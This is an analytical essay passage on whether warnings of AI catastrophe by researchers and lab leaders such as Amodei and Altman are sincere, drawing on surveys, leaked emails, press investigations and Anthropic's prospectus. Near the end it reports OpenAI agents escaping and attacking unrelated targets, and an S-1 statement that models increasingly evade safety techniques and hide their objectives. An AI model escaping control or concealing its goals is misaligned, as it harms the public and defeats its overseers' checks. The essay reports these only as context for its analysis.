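Alexander's reply to the critics depends partly on his claim that experts outside the big companies worry just as much as those inside. The 2023 survey offers some support for this claim. Academics and people in industry gave the same median estimates of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment and 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving an extremely good outcome a median of nearly 13 percent, compared with 10 percent among academics.

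But "industry" covers far more than frontier labs. It includes people who use AI to detect bank fraud or design chips, and whose employers gain nothing from talk of extinction. Two groups can also have the same median even if the more worried half of one gives far higher figures than the more worried half of the other. People in industry were also less likely to take part, and their share of a sample of respondents was 61 percent of their share of a sample of people who didn't respond.

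Seniority offers another rough test of whether rewards affect researchers' answers, since those with long careers have less need for job offers from labs or attention from the press. Among researchers with at least 20 years in their field, 48 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent of all respondents. We would expect this gap if rewards mattered. However, researchers with over 10,000 citations, who could probably work at any lab they liked, were close to the average at 56 percent. People who have spent decades in the field may instead be less worried because they remember earlier predictions about AI that didn't come true.

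In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting exercise that compared AI experts with people from outside the field. Grace and colleagues summarise its estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5–10.0% |
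| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

Incentives and selection could each explain why superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, were the least worried and specialists in existential risk the most. Superforecasters have no career in AI risk to advance, while the specialists would have less to study if there were no existential risk. Selection would produce the same order because people who think extinction is likely have a good reason to specialise in it.

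The nuclear and biological experts are more informative because they gain little from alarm about AI, which could even divert donors from their own subjects. Yet their estimate is close to that of the AI experts, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. But the groups were small, with only 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risk combined and 15 general specialists in Karger's exercise.

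### The main worry

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them to name the one thing that most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, only 3.4 percent named existential risk, which at first seems to contradict the findings above. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers think of AI as a normal technology, and that public debate exaggerates how much they fear extinction.

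The 3 percent figure is low partly because the answers were so varied. No worry reached 11 percent. Bias, which has a large research literature, received 4.5 percent, and environmental damage received 1.3 percent. The team also put some concerns about catastrophe into the related categories of alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent). For example, an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" went under disempowerment, though it would count as catastrophe concern under the definition used here. Adding these three categories to the original 3 percent gives 10.4 percent, but the share of people is probably smaller, because one answer could receive up to three labels.

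Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025) that the share of respondents who named existential risk was similar in academia and industry. This again supports Alexander, but the comparison is imprecise. Only about a quarter of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, and perhaps 30 of them named existential risk, so the survey could easily have missed a gap of a percentage point or more.

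The two groups differed more clearly on other questions. Seven percent of company researchers named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of university researchers. Company researchers were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. If companies rewarded their staff for sounding alarmed, one would expect the opposite, unless the staff say one thing in a survey and another in public.

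### How 3 percent and 47 percent can both be right

O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to choose a single worry, while AI Impacts asked for a probability. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation and gives extinction a 10 percent chance may well answer "misinformation" in the first survey, because it is already happening, and would answer "10" in the second. The researcher would then seem to have ordinary concerns in one survey and an alarming p(doom) in the other, despite holding the same opinion in both.

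The two surveys can be compatible. Suppose 47 of every 100 researchers give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, as in the first AI Impacts question. If one in fourteen of those 47 considers it the biggest problem with AI, just over 3 of the 100 will name it as their main worry.

AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in much the same way. In 2023 they rated 11 possible problems, and 86 percent thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues ordered the problems by how many people chose "extreme", and a catastrophe from a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals came seventh. Someone who hears that half of AI researchers see a serious chance of extinction would probably not expect that ranking.

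Anyone who ranked risks by expected deaths would put a 10 percent chance of extinction far above misinformation, so it is fair to ask whether researchers mean the numbers they write down. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that someone who really believed the chance was one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the question also gave a higher median than those who had thought little about it, 9 percent against 5. This suggests the figures are not just careless guesses, though people who are already frightened probably think about extinction more.

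### A disagreement about speed

Interviews have revealed a clearer difference between labs and universities. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and at universities such as Berkeley and Princeton. Twenty of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about what would happen once AI systems could improve themselves, and the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that progress would become explosive.

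The incentive explanation predicts a gap in this direction, since a company on the verge of explosive progress is a better investment than one that isn't. The Attack Surface, the newsletter in which the interviewer discussed the results, concedes that AI companies have "every incentive to exaggerate" but argues that self-improving AI is no longer safe to dismiss as hype. The gap could also arise because lab researchers see unreleased models before academics do, or because people who expect explosive progress have a reason to join the companies that might cause it. Twenty-five interviews can't separate these explanations.

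Researchers can also disagree about how dangerous AI is because they disagree about how fast it will progress, without anyone exaggerating. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly AI catastrophe about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Suppose an academic and a lab researcher both give such a catastrophe a 2 percent chance under slow progress and a 10 percent chance under rapid progress. If the academic thinks rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, the academic's overall risk estimate is 3.6 percent. If the lab researcher thinks it has a 70 percent chance, the lab researcher's estimate is 7.6 percent, more than twice as high, only because the two expect different speeds of progress.

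The London survey shows a similar pattern. About half of its respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), often understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. Around 5 percent of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who rejected the idea. Researchers' expectations of the technology therefore divided them much more than their type of employer did. A listener who wants to discount a lab employee's warning would do well to ask first how quickly that person expects AI to improve, because that expectation may be a better reason for the discount than the employer is.

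### Support for slowing down

Calling for slower progress is stronger evidence of sincerity than estimating the probability of catastrophe, because AI researchers could lose funding and jobs as a result. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose a slower rate, 39 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one.

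Three years later, more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. It would be risky to treat this large apparent change as a trend, because the 2023 question was about optimism and didn't offer stopping as an option.

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question before the talk, and the mean answer was three times that of the AI researchers. They attribute the gap to the self-selected audience, changes to the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. A poll of AI safety researchers could also differ greatly from a poll of conference authors, so the new majority deserves more weight if its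 members came from a broad sample of the field.

Academics may also have less to lose from a slowdown than lab employees. Most respondents to the London survey thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities. Some of them might welcome a slowdown at frontier labs for professional reasons, whatever they think about extinction risk.

### Who answers and who asks

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume somebody would build machines that outperform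 people at everything, which not every researcher expects.

That objection applies only to the question about extremely bad outcomes. The three questions about extinction don't include the assumption, and they produced similar medians. Dietterich's broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes people take it seriously, is harder to answer, because very few of the London respondents raised the subject unprompted.

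His refusal also raises the possibility that sceptics stayed away. Grace's FAQ gives several reasons to think that their absence didn't distort the result much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Her best argument is that the median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction. She accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more willing than others to respond, but only about 10 percent of respondents had a particular interest in safety.

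In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, as Dietterich apparently did. If all of them thought an extremely bad outcome was almost impossible, the share of researchers giving it at least a 5 percent chance would fall from 58 to about 49 percent. The 85 percent of invitees who never responded create more uncertainty. If they were half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, the true share would be about 33 percent. This would still be a large minority, but headlines about what "most AI researchers" believe would be wrong.

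Non-response is a bigger problem for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, offered them no payment and analysed 4,260 responses, or about 4 percent. AI Impacts paid $50 and heard from 15 percent. In Field's earlier survey of 111 AI experts, one in ten of the people he contacted replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

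The organisations behind the surveys also have interests. AI Impacts was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risk. Grace replies that such surveys have been easy to fund, so there is little need to please anyone, and that much of the money went to participants. A sceptic could answer that the money is easy to find because donors like the results. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data, so outsiders can check their calculations, but they can't change which questions were asked.

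O'Donovan and colleagues have the opposite leaning. They work on responsible innovation, criticise AI Impacts for its focus on existential risk, and urge policymakers to deal with present harms instead of speculating about future ones. Each team asked the kind of question that favoured its own view of what matters. Both found little difference between academia and industry, and this result is more persuasive because neither team needed it to support its view.

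The results of other expert studies depend even more on how the organisers chose and questioned people. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries which AI risks were most urgent. They used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's opinions before revising their own. This helps people correct mistakes and share knowledge, but it also allows the herding that Scharfstein and Stein described. Agreement in the final round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 272 people who had not seen one another's answers.

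### Would researchers say the same in public?

AI Impacts told invitees that it would anonymise the results, so no respondent could gain fame, funding or a better job by giving a high estimate. Still, nearly half put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. This is good evidence against the idea that concern among AI researchers is mainly a public performance. The survey doesn't show whether particular individuals exaggerate in public, because AI Impacts didn't ask anyone to answer under their own name.

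The survey also suggests why some worried researchers might keep quiet. Of the 671 people who answered a question about other people's concerns, 55 percent thought that fears about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Someone who expects colleagues to react this way has a reason to misrepresent their own views, and may not fully trust a promise of confidentiality. AI Impacts sent each person a private link and then paid them, so a nervous employee could fear being identified from their answers.

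A list experiment avoids this problem because nobody can work out most of the individual answers. Suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 AI experts into two equal groups. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I have worked in more than one country" and "I reviewed a paper last month". The second group reads the same four and a fifth: "I think there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction." Everyone reports only how many of the statements they read are true of them.

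If the first group reports an average of 1.90 true statements and the second 2.37, the difference of 0.47 must come from the fifth statement. About 47 percent of the experts agree with it, though nobody knows which ones. The organisers could then ask a third group directly whether they agree with that statement, with their names attached. If only 35 percent agreed, some people would be hiding their concern, as expected if experts are penalised for warning. If 60 percent agreed, some would be exaggerating it, as the critics suspect.

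The method can expose some respondents, because anyone who agrees with all five statements, or with none, reveals their view on the sensitive one. The organisers therefore need statements that rarely produce either result. The estimate is also imprecise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, a list experiment with 2,000 people has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. Reducing it to three points would take about 17,000 people, nearly as many as AI Impacts contacted in 2023 and six times as many as responded.

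AI Impacts and the London team asked their questions directly instead of using this method. It would be most useful at frontier labs, where the suspected rewards and penalties are largest, but there are far fewer people to ask. With 1,000 lab employees, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so the experiment could detect widespread pretence but not a modest amount.

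## What company leaders said in private and in public, 2013 to 2026

A few company leaders have talked about AI for more than a decade, so their statements, unlike a single survey, can show whether their concern about catastrophe began, grew or faded along with the rewards for expressing it. Amodei and Altman have left the fullest record, which includes emails and private notes that lawsuits and reporters made public.

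### Before OpenAI and Anthropic

On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and three others to argue about how to keep a superhuman AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky's nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recorded the discussion and released an edited and paraphrased 62-page transcript (MIRI 2014).

Amodei took the danger of "potentially world-ending AIs" seriously, but he doubted much of what Yudkowsky said about them. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to make people smile and then, once powerful enough, fills the universe with smiley faces instead of happy people. Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. In the MIRI transcript, he suggested that many dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world so badly that they would fail before threatening anyone. He also thought it would be fairly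 easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky expected it to be hard.

Alexander writes that the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The transcript supports a weaker claim about Amodei. He cared about the danger when he had no job in technology and nothing to sell, so profit can't have started his concern. But he was one of the sceptics in the discussion and has become more worried since. In that time he has seen a lot of evidence about AI and acquired a lot of stock in an AI company, and either could have made his warnings stronger.

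By July 2017 Dario Amodei was a research scientist at OpenAI. The blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, sought him out because he worked on machine learning and worried about its risks. That month Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of him and Paul Christiano. Alexander reports that Amodei also told the host he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He made essentially the same argument in 2026.

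Altman's concern also predates his company, but only by months. He published his blog post about the threat to humanity's existence in February 2015. On 25 May he emailed Elon Musk to say he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He had concluded "almost definitely not", so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would own the technology for the world, the staff would get "startup-like compensation" if it worked, and the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

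This email was private, but Altman had something to gain by expressing fear of AI, because he was pitching a project to a very rich man who already feared it. His public blog post is better evidence of concern because it came three months before the pitch, though he could already have been planning a lab. That June he told an audience that AI would probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

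### The founders' emails

On 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, sent an email about an article on a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities that leaves people little time to react. He wrote that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success. But he called sharing everything "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", according to the copy at Internal Tech Emails.

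Sutskever's last three words refer to sharing research, so they don't show that OpenAI warned about danger to attract staff. The email does show that OpenAI's founders considered how a public position would affect hiring, and that they were willing to hold one they expected to abandon. It doesn't show whether they treated their statements about danger the same way. Sutskever's reason for becoming more secretive was a fear of unsafe AI, which he expressed to colleagues eight years before the email became public.

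OpenAI (2024) published the email after Musk sued the company. The main text of its post quotes Sutskever up to "not share the science" and stops just before he mentions recruitment. UPI (2024) printed the whole sentence the next day.

Another early email, in a later selection by OpenAI, suggests a more ordinary way to recruit. It proposes achieving something significant within six to nine months, enough for "key talent around the world to sit up and take notice". Top researchers want to work where the best results come from, so a lab could recruit them without appealing to fear.

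In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk and Altman during a quarrel over who would control a planned for-profit company. They described OpenAI's goal as making the future good and avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", and worried that Musk could become the dictator. They asked Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, noted that his stated reasons had changed, and added, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions, and had kept quiet about their concerns for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

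The letter makes it hard to sort OpenAI's founders into believers and profiteers. Sutskever and Brockman feared what advanced AI could do in the wrong hands, but they also wanted to get rich from it, and they noticed that the wish for money interfered with the concern about safety. They admitted to keeping quiet in the way Kuran's theory describes, even in a group of only four people who all claimed to share the same worry.

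### The New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an 18,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Tech Brew reports that they drew on memos Sutskever compiled and on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. Several of the disputes they describe were conflicts between safety and money.

In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to prevent a catastrophic arms race. By Hedley's account, Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

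OpenAI's executives also discussed a "countries plan", in which governments would compete to fund the company. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said Brockman wanted a prisoner's dilemma in which any country that refused to pay would feel in danger. The New Yorker, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, found that the company dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley thought the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the idea.

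Executives discussed making money from fear of powerful AI, which is the closest the published documents come to what critics suspect. But they meant to use a government's fear of falling behind its rivals, which has little to do with human extinction. The episode also shows a drawback of recruiting people who care about safety, because they may threaten to leave when management proposes something they consider dangerous.

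A second dispute concerned Microsoft's investment in 2019. OpenAI's charter had a "merge and assist" clause that committed it to stop competing with another lab that was closer to building AGI safely and to help that lab instead. Amodei's top demand was to keep that clause. As the deal was closing, he found a provision that let Microsoft block any such merger. According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei left the following year to found Anthropic.

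The third episode is the most relevant to recruitment. When OpenAI announced Leike's superalignment team in 2023, it warned that unaligned AGI might lead to human extinction. Leike told the New Yorker that the company's promise to give the team a fifth of its computing power was "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1 and 2 percent. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic.

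The two percentages may not be comparable, because the pledge covered what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and the lower figure may refer to a larger total at a later date. Even so, Leike's remark is the clearest statement by an insider that talk of catastrophic danger helped a lab keep its staff, though he doesn't say that OpenAI made the promise for that purpose. People also stayed because OpenAI offered resources for their work, which a warning alone wouldn't have provided.

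OpenAI disputes that it reserved its better hardware for profitable work. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reports that Altman called the profile "incendiary". In its most damaging quotation, an OpenAI representative answered the reporters' request to interview researchers on existential safety with "That's not, like, a thing." An OpenAI researcher known as roon replied that alignment was still one of the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most computing power. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, agrees that it does a good deal of alignment work but doubts that this work would control a superintelligence.

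### What selected documents can prove

Somebody chose each of these documents for a purpose. Musk and OpenAI were opponents in court, and each released emails that helped its own case. Sutskever compiled his memos to persuade a board to dismiss Altman. Amodei's notes record years of quarrels with Altman, who is now his main competitor. Mowshowitz considers the New Yorker article mostly fair, but also places it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. Even MIRI's transcript was edited, and MIRI published its summary only after everyone involved was happy with it.

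The records from 2013 and 2015 show that Amodei and Altman voiced their concern before they had companies to promote. They don't show how strongly either man believed what he said, because people may flatter donors and colleagues in private messages too. A few dozen emails also can't establish what executives usually said to one another, since they leave out the rest of the correspondence and any unrecorded conversations.

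Musk alleged in his 2024 complaint that Altman had exploited Musk's fear of AI, so Musk's lawyers had a motive and the legal power to look for proof that Altman's own fear was fake. The trial exposed emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Yet the founders' best-known emails contain no plan to exaggerate the risk of extinction to win staff, customers or investors. This is modest evidence against a deliberate scheme, though sensible people running one would avoid putting it in writing.

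The verdict adds no evidence on this point because the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims.

### Large technology companies and specialised labs

Most leaders of the companies with the most AI to sell did not warn of extinction, which is evidence against the idea that such warnings sell AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement, but by late 2024 Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology company who had said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence.

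| Leader | What they said about the danger |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2016) | Fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon (2018) | The idea of an AI overlord that kills us all was "overhyped" |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft (2023) | "Not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" |
| Tim Cook, Apple (2023) | Called for regulation when asked about extinction, without answering the question |
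| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (2023) | AI was "no different than how microwaves work" |

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told 60 Minutes in 2023 that humanity could at some point lose control of AI, but he didn't campaign on the issue. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement, but around the same time its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wasn't worried.

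The marketing explanation fits this comparison only if warnings help small labs but not giant companies. A warning could frighten a giant company's customers, regulators and shareholders, and the company can already get all the attention it wants. A small lab needs staff, donors and reporters, so it might gain from a warning that would hurt Microsoft. This is plausible for OpenAI in 2015 but less so for the OpenAI and Anthropic of 2026, which are themselves giants. Nvidia's market value also grew about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, while Huang was comparing AI to a kitchen appliance, so fear was clearly not necessary for selling AI to investors.

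At least one executive privately thought warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his talk of AI danger. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI. The dismissive statements in the table deserve suspicion too, because the speakers had an obvious reason to sound calm.

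Selection explains the gap between companies better than sincerity alone, since Nadella and Bezos may believe what they say as firmly as Amodei does. The people who started specialised labs in the 2010s already expected machines to surpass humans, when most of the industry thought the idea absurd. Many had reached that view by reading and arguing about its dangers, so on this account they were worried before they founded their labs. Nadella and Cook rose through companies that sold software and phones, where nobody needed an opinion on superintelligence.

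Selection explains which leaders were concerned at the outset, but not how much they said about it afterward. How much they said changed a good deal after 2023, while the same people remained in charge.

### Softer words, 2023 to 2025

Altman began to sound more cheerful within months of signing the extinction statement. In an interview in November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to the labour market. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he promised that "we'll all get better stuff". He acknowledged in the same essay that nobody had solved alignment, but compared the problem to social media algorithms that keep people scrolling.

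His advice to the Senate changed more sharply. In May 2023 he proposed a new agency to license the most powerful models. In May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race, he said that requiring government approval to release such models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He said little about extinction at either hearing, so the reversal is better evidence about his support for regulation than about his p(doom). His audience had also changed, from senators anxious about ChatGPT to a Republican majority that wanted to hear about competition with China.

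Altman's changes fit a pattern Mowshowitz describes, in which Altman played the risks up when that was useful and down when it wasn't. But Mowshowitz adds that Altman may have stayed candid for longer than was good for the business. The change may also have been sincere, since the chatbots of 2024 mostly did as users asked, and someone who had expected worse could reasonably have become less afraid.

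Amodei softened his public message too. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay on how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. He didn't withdraw his warnings, but he gave hope much more space. Both leaders talked less about catastrophe as their companies became richer and better known. If warnings had been profitable advertising for a large AI company, they would probably have given more of them.

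The change also appears in OpenAI's tax filings. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to describe its mission to the US tax authority each year, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared all the versions. In the early versions, OpenAI said it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology". In those for 2022 and 2023, it described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, omits both the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and says only that OpenAI will ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

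The same form has a space for an organisation's most significant activities, and the New Yorker found that OpenAI no longer mentioned safety there either. OpenAI explained that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and its website still describes safety as part of its mission. Few customers or job applicants read tax forms, so the deletions are unlikely to have been made for public relations. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University, who first noticed the new mission statement, thinks the deletions will make it harder to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety.

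Investors contributed to this by asking OpenAI to loosen commitments that set it apart from an ordinary company. Microsoft's veto in 2019 weakened the merge-and-assist clause. In late 2024, investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional for-profit structure, with no cap on profits.

### The warnings return

In January 2026 Amodei renewed the warning in a long essay, while trying to distance himself from doomers. He thought "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often sounded like religion or science fiction. But he regretted that opinion had since swung towards optimism, because "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and Altman responded in a blog post, writing, "The fear and anxiety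 about AI is justified" (Semafor, *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI*, 2026).

In June, Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown, on the condition that its global competitors agreed and it could be enforced. According to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), the company had filed confidentially to go public only days before, at a valuation of $965 billion, and critics had long accused it of "doom marketing".

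On 12 September, shortly after Coxon's resignation, Amodei himself called for pacing frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a three-step plan and gives two reasons for acting. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's escaped agents had behaved like a fanatical collective, attacking targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

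1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it too. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that within nine hours the four biggest labs went from feuding to agreeing on a slower pace, "even at a cost".

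So far the burden has fallen mainly on future plans. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei made the actual slowdown depend on other companies and governments, and argued that a coordinated version need not sacrifice anyone's commercial advantage. In signaling theory, an offer to slow down if everyone else does reveals little, since an executive who felt no fear could make it safely. But a frightened executive might make the same offer, because slowing down alone could hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Admitting outside evaluators who can report what they see reveals more, because they might embarrass the company, and a company that only pretended to care about safety would have more to hide.

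Saving money is a more interesting selfish motive than publicity. Frontier labs spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and an agreement to slow down could reduce that spending for all of them while preserving their lead over smaller companies. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. Evaluators could verify that the companies had slowed down, but not whether they had agreed to it because they feared AI or because they wanted to save money.

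In November, while Amodei was outlining legislation, Altman and Brockman published their own plan, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Under the proposal, labs would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

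The proposal was a long way from Altman's 2025 testimony, though he was now asking the labs to agree on limits, not asking the government to approve models. It was further still from Brockman's "How do we win?" OpenAI gives up nothing until the labs choose a limit that one of its models would exceed and someone with the power to check compliance. But the proposal is very specific, and the public can hold both men to it later.

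The warnings returned when the White House was hostile and both companies were courting investors. They also followed an event that had frightened people who held no shares in either company. This timing fits sincere alarm better than an attempt to win political favour, although, given the stock-market plans, alarm could also have been good for sales.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can sue a company over false or missing information in its prospectus, which makes a prospectus a different kind of evidence from an essay. Anthropic's S-1, the form American companies file before first selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that some people within Anthropic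 share this concern.

Anthropic also says in the filing that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may therefore become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It adds that the entire insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length is a poor measure of fear, however, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words to describe its own risks.

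Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include the risk of extinction, whatever its executives believe. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, so omitting the danger would be hard to defend in court after an accident. The passage therefore shows neither a marketing motive nor what executives privately believe. It does put the company on record, and competitors and plaintiffs can quote it against the company.

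Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was struck by how little Anthropic says about the danger in its filing. By his reading, the company mentions existential risk briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. Anthropic tells investors that it will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down alone. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to shareholders at length but includes little about risks to everyone else.

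The sharpest contrast is over AI that improves itself. In September Amodei wrote that labs must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presented it in its prospectus as the core of its business plan and said it would lose to its rivals without it. The two statements give very different impressions, and Anthropic gave investors the one more likely to reassure them, though the statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can be careful in pursuing something it needs.

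Anthropic described the danger of its product more plainly to the general public than to buyers of its stock. The marketing explanation predicts the reverse, because if the risk of extinction were the best argument for the product's power, the prospectus would be the place to make it.

The filing also shows that Anthropic's founders keep control through a special class of shares. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to protect its public purpose. How firmly Anthropic is bound to its safety mission therefore depends largely on the same small group of people whose sincerity is in question.

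### Would a marketing plot be foolish?

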